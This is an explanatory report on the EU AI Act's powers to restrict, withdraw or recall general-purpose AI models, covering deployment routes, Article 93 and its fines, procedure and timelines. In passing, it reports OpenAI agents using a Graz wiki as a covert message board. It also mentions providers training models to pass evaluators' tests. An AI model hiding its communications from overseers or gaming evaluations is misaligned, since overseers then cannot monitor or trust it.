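# Legal powers to compel withdrawal or recall of general-purpose AI models

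## What does it mean to withdraw or recall an AI model?

Governments have long been able to order dangerous products out of use, such as cars with faulty brakes or contaminated medicines. The European Commission has had a similar power over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law, allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

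When a model already in use proves dangerous, whether the law can get it out of use, and do so sooner than the provider would on its own, depends largely on where the copies are. One model can exist in a great many copies, and its provider may hold only some of them.

### How a model reaches its users

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes a trained model's weights as the billions of numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. People who don't have both the weights and a suitable computer use the model by sending requests to someone who does.

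The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give nine examples of how a company can place a model on the EU market. They include a chatbot on a website, a mobile app, a programming interface, a cloud service, a file for download and a copy on a customer's own machines. For a recall, the important difference between these routes is whose computers hold the weights.

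The provider's own app is the simplest case. A user's question goes to servers that the provider runs or rents, and only the answer comes back. The provider keeps the copy of the model and can cut off access for one account or all of them.

Businesses can reach the same model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers automatically. The weights remain on the provider's servers, but a company now sits between the provider and the end users. The AI Act calls this company a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. An insurer might build a claims assistant on another company's model, for customers who may not know that the provider exists. The insurer can switch off the assistant, and the provider can switch off the model underneath it.

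An interface also lets a business keep using a fixed version of a model, called a pinned version, after newer ones appear. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Opus 4.5 under an identifier that ends in the date 20251101, and software that uses this identifier keeps getting that version until Anthropic retires it. Businesses pin versions because a new one may behave differently in software they have already tested.

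When a cloud reseller offers a model, the provider may not control the copy that customers use. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to many companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, a provider delivers its model to AWS, which then makes a full copy in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The providers have no access to those accounts. Amazon therefore has to switch the model off, and the provider can only ask it to do so or rely on their contract.

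Google Cloud offers the Claude models in two forms, one that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the Anthropic-managed form among the platforms that Anthropic operates itself, and lists Bedrock and the Google-managed form among those whose operators set their own retirement dates. Two Google Cloud customers may therefore depend on different companies to turn off the same model.

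A contract can close some of this gap. AWS's *Model lifecycle* page warns that Bedrock's dates may differ from those the model's provider publishes, but it makes an exception for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's retirement terms on Bedrock, including the exceptions for safety.

Many customers also want a model adapted to their work. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, produces a derivative, a modified version with its own weights. When a customer fine-tunes through an online service, the host ordinarily keeps the new weights and the customer can use them. The host then decides what happens to the derivative when the original goes out of service. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same day as the model beneath them. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud, lets them run for about another year. A company that fine-tuned the August 2024 version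 of GPT-4o would lose its derivative on 14 January 2027 at OpenAI, and on 1 October 2027 under the schedule that Microsoft had published by June 2026. These dates are commercial and unrelated to danger, but they show that shutting down a model does not automatically shut down its derivatives.

Finally, some providers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model, run it without an internet connection, fine-tune it and pass it on. OpenAI released two such models under a permissive licence in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that once the models were out, attackers could retrain them for harm and the company would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access. The website that hosts the files can stop new downloads, and a cloud company that offers the model can drop it from its catalogue, but nobody can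 switch off all the existing copies, because each is controlled by whoever holds it.

EU law treats the developer as the responsible party even when someone else hosts the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a company develops a model and uploads it to someone else's online repository, the company is the provider, not the repository.

### Five ways to take a model away

An authority may ask for a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall. A restriction limits where, to whom or in what form a provider supplies a model. A withdrawal stops further supply of a product that is still in the supply chain. A recall takes back, takes out of service or disables a product that users already have. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines withdrawal and recall along these lines, but for AI systems and not for the models inside them.

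The other two terms come from engineering and commerce. In a rollback, a provider quickly replaces a faulty version of a model with an earlier one. Deprecation is the scheduled retirement of a model, which the provider announces in advance. A deprecated model still works until its retirement date, when requests to it begin to fail.

Providers often deprecate models, mostly for routine reasons. Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones. It promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models but sometimes only two weeks for previews, and it reserves the right to move faster if it has "safety or compliance concerns".

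Suppose a company called Alder sells a model called Heron. The current version, Heron 2.1, is available through Alder's chat app and its programming interface, and Alder has also published the weights. One person uses the app, an insurer has set its claims software to use only Heron 2.1, and a student has downloaded the weights to a home computer. Testers then find that Heron 2.1 will help almost anyone break into hospital networks.

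| What Alder does | App user | Insurer with the pinned version | Student with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction: limits Heron 2.1 to businesses that it has vetted | Loses Heron 2.1 | Keeps it, after passing the vetting | Keeps a working copy |
| Withdrawal: accepts no new customers and removes the download | Keeps it, having already signed up | Keeps it | Keeps a working copy, though later visitors find no official download |
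| Recall: disables Heron 2.1 for everyone it serves | Loses it at once | Requests fail, and the claims software stops until the insurer connects another model | Receives a request to delete the copy, which Alder cannot enforce from a distance |
| Rollback: puts Heron 2.0 back in the app | Gets answers from Heron 2.0, perhaps without noticing | Stays on the faulty version unless Alder also disables it | Keeps a working copy |
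| Deprecation: announces retirement in six months | Moves to a newer version by that date | Has six months to test a replacement | Keeps a working copy |

The student's column hardly changes, as expected, but the insurer's is less obvious. Rollback is the least disruptive of the quick remedies because the service stays up, but customers pin a version so that the provider cannot change the model their software uses. Alder could fix its app in an afternoon and leave the dangerous version running in every business that had pinned it. To reach those businesses, it has to disable Heron 2.1, which breaks without warning software that people may rely on.

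Withdrawal is hard to apply to anything that runs on a provider's servers. A carmaker supplies each car once, but Alder supplies Heron every time someone sends a request. An order to stop supplying Heron could therefore mean closing the service to new customers, as in the table, or refusing all further requests. Refusing all further requests would have the same effect as a recall, at least for the copies that Alder runs.

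None of the five requires anyone to destroy the model. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the models it retires and hopes to make them available again at some point. A provider that has disabled a model on its own servers can usually restore it, so a mistaken recall is easier to undo than if a product had been scrapped, although the interruption will already have harmed customers.

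### Ability, duty and power

In public debate, people tend to call all of this a "kill switch". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) objects that the phrase makes a legal and institutional problem look like a search for a reliable off-button. The phrase covers at least three separate questions: whether anyone is technically able to stop the model, whether the law requires the provider to keep that ability, and whether a public authority has the power to order its use.

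Suppose first that Alder has published no weights and runs its model, Heron, only on its own servers, in a country with no law on withdrawing or recalling AI models. Alder can turn Heron off within minutes, but it has no legal duty to keep that ability, and no minister can order Alder to use it.

Suppose Alder now publishes the weights, and the legislature responds with a statute requiring Alder to be able to halt every copy of Heron. Alder cannot meet this duty, and the statute gives no authority the power to order a halt. Suppose the legislature then repeals the statute and allows a minister to order the recall of any dangerous model. The minister now has the power to order a recall, but Alder has no standing duty to prepare for one, and an order would not stop the student's copy from running.

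Existing law has the same gaps. When a US export-control order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and within hours, as Rozenshtein recounts, it pulled both models for everyone. No federal statute had required Anthropic to be able to do this, and the government did not publish the legal basis for its order. The AI Act requires that whoever oversees a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Perez points out that this provision does not settle who may order a halt or on what evidence.

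The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, puts the two legal elements in separate subsections. One would require large AI companies to maintain the means to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The other would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. A company could violate the first without ever receiving an order under the second. In the announcement of the bill from Rep. Lieu's office, one supporter argued that no current law guarantees that the makers of the most powerful models can shut them down when something goes wrong. That argument concerns the missing duty, and it would hold even if all of those companies could already shut their models down.

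Some evidence suggests that whether authority or practical means is missing depends on the kind of system. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 cases of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical means to intervene but no clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and systems that act on their own, there was mostly no practical means to intervene. Because the cases come from a public database of reported incidents and cover AI of every kind, the proportions are at best a rough guide to what would happen with a general-purpose model.

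## What can the European Commission order a provider to do?

In the EU, only the Commission can order a provider to take a general-purpose model off the market. National authorities supervise many of the products that companies build on such models, but Article 88 of the AI Act reserves supervision of the models themselves to the Commission. Article 93 gives it the power to remove a dangerous model.

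The first paragraph allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider:

- (a) take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- (c) restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Articles 53 and 54 set out the basic duties of providers, with some exemptions for open-weight models. A provider must document how it built and tested the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A request under (a) therefore mostly concerns paperwork. Under (b), the Commission might ask for a stronger filter against dangerous questions or better security around the weights, but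 only under (c) can it ask the provider to take the model away from people.

Recall is the harshest measure but has the loosest condition. The Commission can ask for a better filter under (b) only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. For a recall under (c), the text requires no evaluation, no finding that the provider broke the law and no particular level of risk. The only condition on (c) is "where necessary and appropriate", which opens the paragraph and so applies to all three measures.

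Those words still have some force because they echo the EU principle of proportionality, under which a measure must suit its aim and the authority must choose the mildest one that works. For example, Heron 2.1, the model made by the imaginary company Alder, helps people break into hospital networks. A recall is unnecessary if a new filter would stop that, but much easier to defend if users have already got around three filters. However, the text does not specify how much evidence the Commission needs, how long a measure lasts or what Alder must show to get Heron back on the market. Perez found gaps of this kind in all forty of the AI governance instruments he surveyed.

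Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Article 93 does not require an extreme case. Regnier was describing how the Commission intends to use the power, and the Commission could change that approach without any change in the law.

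### Could the Commission recall a smaller model?

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, is serious enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole, and can spread widely through the products built on them. It is unclear whether the Commission can order providers to recall only these models or any general-purpose model.

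Article 51 provides two routes into the class. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the 2024 text of the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in under twelve days. The provider must then notify the Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception.

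The Commission can also designate a model that has not reached the threshold. The criteria it lists include how the model performs in evaluations, how many users it has, how easily it scales and what tools it can use.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose if its training used at least about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. Many models fall below both thresholds. The uncertainty about (c) concerns models between the two.

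The wording of Article 93 favours reading point (c), on restriction, withdrawal and recall, as covering all general-purpose models. Unlike point (b), point (c) does not mention systemic risk. Article 93(3), on commitments that a provider offers during talks with the AI Office, refers to a model "with systemic risk", while the opening of Article 93(1) refers simply to providers. The legislators evidently could have added the same limit there if they had wanted it. Point (a), on compliance with Articles 53 and 54, must also cover models without systemic risk, because those articles do. Recital 164, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also supports this reading. It connects risk mitigation with "identified systemic risks" and then lists restriction, withdrawal and recall as further measures.

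The case for a narrower power rests on the structure of the paragraph. If the three points are in order of severity, it would be strange for the most severe measure to require less than the one before it. A provider could argue that a recall requires at least the serious concern that (b) demands, and that a model outside the systemic-risk class can never give rise to that concern. The European Commission's explanation of its powers slightly supports this reading, since it includes withdrawal and recall among the powers over "providers of the most advanced models". But that page explains what changed for those providers on 2 August 2026 and doesn't address whether the Commission has the same power over others.

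The broader reading seems better. The ladder argument gives a court good reason to expect strong evidence before a recall, but it only weakly supports adding words that the legislators left out. A plausible reason for (c) not to require an evaluation is that a real emergency may leave no time for one.

The dispute may matter less in practice than it appears to, because the Commission could designate a sufficiently dangerous smaller model as having systemic risk and then request its recall. The narrower reading would add a step and some delay. The difference would be larger where the problem is unrelated to advanced capabilities. If the provider of a small model refused to adopt the copyright policy that Article 53 requires, the Commission could fine it under either reading, but could ask it to take the model off the market only under the broader one, and would then have to explain why a fine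 was not enough.

### What the three words mean for a model on a server

Article 93 uses "recall" and "withdraw" for models, although the Act defines these terms only for AI systems, the finished products that people use.

Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal for systems, and the obvious solution of reading "model" for "system" fits badly in places. A recall concerns systems that the provider has made available to deployers, and the Act does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. Read literally, a recall would therefore not cover the private users of Alder's chat app. A withdrawal concerns systems "in the supply chain", which a model on its provider's own computers arguably never enters.

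Restriction is easier to apply to models, because the definition of "making available on the market" includes them. It means supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Alder is arguably supplying Heron for use on that market whenever its servers answer a request from a customer in Lyon. The Commission could therefore ask Alder to restrict the supply to zero, without having to decide whether the result was a withdrawal or a recall. When a model runs on the provider's own servers, restriction, withdrawal and recall can all require the provider to stop answering requests.

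A Commission order would probably require Alder to cut off access to Heron only in the EU, because the definition refers to the Union market. Alder could comply by refusing requests from the 27 member states while Heron kept running in Chicago. Sorting users by location is easier than sorting them by nationality, which Anthropic could not do reliably in June 2026. Someone in Lyon could still use a VPN to appear to be in Chicago, and the Commission would have to decide how much of this evasion it would accept.

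Whether the Commission orders a recall matters more for copies that Alder no longer controls, because only a recall would require Alder to try to disable them. Alder may not have to succeed, since the definitions describe measures by their aim and do not mention results.

### Why a "request" binds

Companies can refuse some requests under EU law. For example, the AI Office can send a company a "simple request" for information about an AI system, but must tell the company that replying is optional.

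Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

For a provider with a turnover of EUR 40 billion, the calculation is:

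0.03 × EUR 40 billion = EUR 1.2 billion

This is the maximum fine. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. The provider can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The EUR 15 million figure matters only to providers with a turnover below EUR 500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is the larger amount. For a start-up with EUR 20 million in annual sales, the maximum fine would be three quarters of a year's revenue. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, reads the Act's fines as based on the turnover of the whole corporate group. On that reading, a large technology company could not reduce the fine by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

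The maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind when a company is growing fast. If a provider's turnover doubles from EUR 40 billion to EUR 80 billion, the maximum is still EUR 1.2 billion, or 1.5% of its current turnover.

A fine of EUR 1.2 billion is about eleven days of worldwide turnover for the EUR 40 billion company, or about 44 days of European sales if a quarter of its sales were in the EU. A provider that looked only at the fine might decide that defiance was cheaper than losing the EU market for a year. But the fine would be a larger share of profit than of turnover, and the company would also have to explain to customers, courts and investors why it was still selling a model that the Commission considered dangerous. Most large companies would probably comply while they challenged the request, but a provider with few European assets and little reputation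 to protect might not.

### Can the Commission fine by the day, or block a model itself?

Regulators often respond to defiance with a periodic penalty, which grows every day until the company complies. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in the sentence on how to calculate the amount, but the sentence that grants the Commission its power covers only fines. The reference to periodic payments looks like a leftover from drafting and would be a weak basis for a daily penalty.

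The legislators also had a chance to fill the gap in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many parts of the Act. It created daily penalties for cases about AI systems, listing the orders they can enforce and setting a maximum amount, but providers of models still face only the fine. If Alder ignored a recall request, a longer refusal could raise the fine, but only up to the ceiling. The Commission might then make a new request and fine Alder again for ignoring it, but Alder would surely argue that it was being fined twice for the same conduct.

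The Commission cannot switch the model off either. Under Article 93 it can only ask the provider to act. Neither that article nor Article 101 allows it to seize servers, instruct internet companies to block a website or order a cloud company to stop hosting someone else's model. Heron could keep running while the Commission prepared a fine and defended it in court. When the enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described them as if the Commission would do the blocking itself, and Regnier used much the same terms a month later.

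### What providers have promised to do anyway

Many providers have already promised to remove a dangerous model without waiting for a request. They made this promise by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which includes it in Measure 4.2. The Code is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, and signing it helps providers show that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed, although Meta announced in 2025 that it would not.

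Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, supplying or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must reduce them before it proceeds. Where necessary, it must hold back a model not yet on the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall one that is. It must also add safeguards and reassess the risks.

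This starts earlier than Article 93. It can apply before release, and the risk need only be approaching an unacceptable level. It also allows the model to return once a new assessment finds the risks acceptable, a point that Article 93 leaves open. The weakness is that the provider makes the assessment, against criteria it has largely written itself. If Alder's managers sincerely believe that Heron's filters are good enough, they can keep selling Heron without breaking the promise as they understand it.

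Breaking a commitment made under the code of practice is not a separate offence. A recital in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text that became the Omnibus, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". Signing one does not create a presumption that the provider complies with the law. The binding duty is in Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching that duty, and must take commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

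### The stronger powers over AI systems

The Act has a second set of rules for restricting, withdrawing and recalling AI systems. Heron is a model, while Alder's chat app is a system because it combines Heron with an interface, filters and instructions. A claims assistant that an insurer builds on Heron is another system, with a different provider.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check products such as toys and electrical goods, enforce the rules for most systems. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, it tells the company to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company misses the deadline, Article 79 requires the authority to prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states.

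Articles 80 to 83 deal with special cases, including systems that a provider has wrongly classed as low-risk, disputes between countries over a national measure, and high-risk systems that follow every rule but are still dangerous. Under Article 83, an authority can have a high-risk system recalled if its provider repeatedly fails to fix a formal defect, such as a missing declaration of conformity. These provisions specify much of what Article 93 leaves unclear, including whether the authority must find a breach before it acts.

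The AI Office supervises an AI system in place of national authorities when the same company makes both the system and its underlying model. It already had powers over such systems under the 2024 Act, but the Omnibus made it the only authority responsible for them and extended its role to systems from companies in the same group as the model's provider. Under the amended Article 75, it also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for AI in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control and the courts, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

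The AI Office is legally the Commission, so the same institution has different powers depending on whether it acts against Alder's app or the model inside it. For the app, the Omnibus allows the AI Office to inspect Alder's premises in the EU, find that Alder has broken the rules and order it to comply by a deadline. It can enforce the order with penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a provider with a turnover of EUR 40 billion, the maximum is about EUR 5.5 million a day. At that rate, the total would equal the maximum fine for ignoring a recall request about the model after 219 days, and keep rising.

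The Omnibus also gives the AI Office powers from a 2019 regulation on product checks, including the power to order a withdrawal or recall. The Council of the European Union's text confirms that the AI Office may use that regulation's list of corrective measures directly. If a serious risk remains and no other effective means is available, the regulation also allows an authority to make internet companies restrict access to a website or app. This is the closest thing to a power to block access without the provider's help, and the rules on models do not include it.

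| | Heron, the model | Alder's chat app | Another company's product built on Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Commission | The AI Office, which is part of the Commission | Usually a national authority |
| Main provisions | Articles 93 and 101 | Articles 75 to 75d | Articles 79 to 83 |
| How it removes the product | Requests that the provider do so | Orders the provider to do so | Orders the provider to act, then takes its own measures |
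| Daily penalties | No | Yes | Depends on national law |
| Can make internet companies restrict access | No | Yes, as a last resort against a serious risk | Yes, as a last resort against a serious risk |

The AI Office must notify the national authority before ordering a system off that country's market. The detailed enforcement procedure is still in draft. In November 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, broadly supported the draft but proposed changes, including better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

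The stronger powers may be of little use against the most dangerous models, because they depend on the rules for AI systems. Most of the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, and a general chatbot would not usually count as high-risk. The main rules that already apply to a chat app prohibit certain uses of AI and require companies to be open about others. Since 2 December 2026, for example, they have banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable precautions. If Alder's app broke this rule, the AI Office could order it off the market and charge Alder for every day of delay.

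Helping criminals break into hospital networks is harder to fit under any of those rules. It looks much more like a systemic risk of the model. If so, the Commission could only make a request under Article 93 and threaten a single fine. The advantage of this weaker power is that a recall of the model would also cut off every business that uses Heron through Alder's programming interface, whereas removing the app would not.

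## How long would an EU order take, and what has the Commission done so far?

In an emergency, the Commission could lawfully ask a provider to recall a model on the same day it decided to act. Otherwise, it must first give the provider at least ten working days to respond. Neither timetable includes the time the Commission needs to discover a problem and gather evidence, which the law leaves almost unlimited. By early December 2026, four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had sent dozens of requests for information but no publicly known request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

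### How the Commission learns of a problem

The first report will often come from the provider. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not turn that phrase into a number of days, but the Code of Practice does for the companies that have signed it. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory that learns of its model's involvement in an incident must send a first report within:

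- two days, if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure;
- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days, for a death;
- fifteen days, for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

These deadlines depend on what the provider knows and how it classifies the incident. If criminals used Heron, the model made by the imaginary company Alder, to shut down a hospital's network and the damage was irreversible, Alder would have two days to report it. Alder might conclude that it had five days if it believed the hospital could restore everything from backups.

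Outsiders can't easily check whether a provider reported on time. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Cornelißen writes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks before the public confirmation, and that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived.

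The Commission also has sources of information that don't depend on the provider. Companies that build products on a model can lodge a complaint against its provider under Article 89. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for these companies and a tool for whistleblowers.

In June, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the AI Board, which consists of representatives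 of the member states. The Commission can also act without an alert, and it faces no deadline to act after receiving one.

### Gathering the evidence

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that a provider must keep and any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Each request must include a deadline, but the Act leaves its length to the Commission. A provider that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

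The next step is to test the model itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, a law firm's copy of the provision, lists two grounds for doing so. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without first requesting information, so this ground would be faster in an emergency. In both cases, the AI Office must consult the Board beforehand.

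*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed rules for evaluations. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies what access it wants and by when. It can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model, and for as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider turn off any logging of the evaluators' work. Without those logs, the provider would find it harder to learn the tests and train the model to pass them.

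Recruiting outside experts could take weeks, because the Commission normally has to publish a call for applicants. It can avoid this by appointing members of the scientific panel directly. The provider may object that an expert is not independent, but nothing in the regulation pauses the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

Some testing may already be under way when a problem appears. By 10 September 2026, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. As Article 93 is worded, a request for a stronger filter depends on an Article 92 evaluation but a recall does not, so the Commission could rely on ENISA's results straight away. If the EU courts decided that a recall also requires an evaluation, the Commission would have to complete one first, and the Act sets no minimum or maximum length for that.

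### Talks and binding commitments

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. Cornelißen describes this as usual, but Article 93(2) makes it optional and sets no time limit.

During the talks, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. Under Article 93(3), the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, Alder might offer to restrict Heron's hacking abilities, within 48 hours, to security firms it has vetted. That would protect hospitals sooner than a recall after a full hearing, and Alder would keep most of its customers.

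Alder could also use the talks to stall. The AI Office's best protection is that it can end them at any time and go straight to a request. If Alder later broke its commitments, the Commission could reopen any fine proceedings it had closed.

### The ten-day hearing

Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models their procedural rights by applying Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the regulation on product checks, with whatever changes the context requires.

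Article 18 (EUR-Lex, 2024) requires an authority to give the company at least ten working days to present its side before taking a measure. The authority must also state the exact grounds for the measure and tell the company how to challenge it.

Suppose the Commission tells Alder on Monday 11 January 2027 that it intends to request a recall of Heron. Under the implementing regulation's counting rules, the reply period starts on the next working day, so Alder has until the end of Monday 25 January to reply. The Commission could make the request on 26 January, fifteen days after the notice. Public holidays would delay that date.

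The authority may act before hearing the company only if urgency makes a prior hearing impossible. The reason must be health, safety or another public interest that the relevant law protects, which under the AI Act includes fundamental rights and democracy. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

Read literally, Article 18 requires either ten working days for a hearing or, under its exception, no prior hearing at all, but many real cases would call for something in between. If Heron was helping criminals but the next attack seemed days away, the Commission could hardly wait two weeks, but it could easily give Alder 24 hours to reply. Nothing in Article 18 prevents it from doing so under the exception. A short hearing would also make the request easier to defend, because Alder might point out an error or propose a quicker fix.

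It is less clear whether the Commission must also hold a hearing before earlier steps. Article 18 applies to "any measure, decision or order", and the Commission requests access to a model by decision. If Alder were entitled to ten working days before that decision too, an ordinary case that included an evaluation would take at least two weeks longer. The Commission could reply that the hearing protects companies from final measures, not from investigation. That reading seems more sensible, but Alder could rely on the wording of Article 18 to dispute it.

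### What the 2026 regulation leaves open

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers took effect. It covers evaluations and fines but not requests under Article 93, so there is no detailed procedure for requesting a withdrawal or recall, apart from Article 18 and the general rules on counting and extending deadlines. The Commission does not have to open formal proceedings before making such a request. Neither Article 93 nor the regulation specifies how long a recall lasts or how a provider can get one lifted.

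Alder would therefore have more detailed protection against a fine than against a recall. Before a fine, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and must let it see the documents behind them. Before a recall, Alder gets ten working days to respond, or none in an emergency, and would have to rely on the general right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to see its file. The difference makes some sense because a dangerous model may need urgent action, but a recall could easily cost Alder more than the fine.

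Article 5(3) of the regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens fine proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It may do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another protected public interest, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

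This condition is stricter than the one for a recall, which doesn't require a breach of the Act. The interim power would be more useful for a model still in testing, because a provider can't withdraw or recall something it has never supplied. However, its legal basis looks weaker. The Act authorised the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and fine proceedings, and Alder could argue that a new power to keep models off the market goes beyond that. Article 101 also doesn't list ignoring an interim measure as a ground for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the underlying breach.

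### The shortest lawful timetable

The table shows the fastest route to a recall that the law appears to allow, if the Commission already has enough evidence.

| Step | Ordinary case | Urgent case | Does the law fix its length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Can skip | Can skip | No, the Commission sets the deadline |
| Evaluation | Can skip, unless the courts require one | Can skip, unless the courts require one | No |
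| Structured dialogue | Can skip | Can skip | No |
| Notice and hearing | At least 10 working days | After the request | Only the minimum for an ordinary case |
| Request for recall | Day 15 at the earliest | Day 0 | No |
| Time for the provider to comply | The Commission decides | The Commission decides | No |

An ordinary case would probably take months, because the Commission would rarely want to defend a recall in court without first questioning the provider and testing the model. Even in an urgent case, officials would need time to draft the request and get it approved. If Alder then refused to comply, the Commission could not fine it for at least another three weeks.

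Alder could ask the EU's General Court to annul the request. Article 18 refers to remedies under national law, but the Commission is an EU institution, so the case would belong in the EU courts. Alder could probably bring the challenge even though the measure is called a "request", because refusing one can lead to a fine.

Alder would have about two months to bring the case, and a judgment could easily take more than a year. Suing would not suspend the recall. Alder would have to apply separately for a suspension and show that it had an arguable case, that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweighed the public's. EU judges rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable, since money can make up for it later. Court review is therefore unlikely to slow a recall much, and a mistaken recall could stay in place for a long time unless the Commission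 lifted it.

### Models from before August 2025

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. This longer transition period covers the August 2024 version of GPT-4o but not the open-weight models that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025.

Until August 2027, the Commission can do little about missing paperwork for an older model, and interim measures would be hard to justify because the provider is not yet breaking any duty. A recall does not depend on a breach, so on the wording of Article 93 the Commission could request one for an older model today. The provider could reply that it has until 2027 to meet its obligations, including the obligation to comply with such requests. That argument is weakest in an emergency, where accepting it would mean that EU law allowed a known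 danger to continue for months because of the model's age.

The transition period matters little for the newest and most capable models, with one possible exception. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally count a model and the later versions its provider develops from the same large training run as one model. A provider that kept improving a model from early 2025 might therefore claim the extra time for its latest version.

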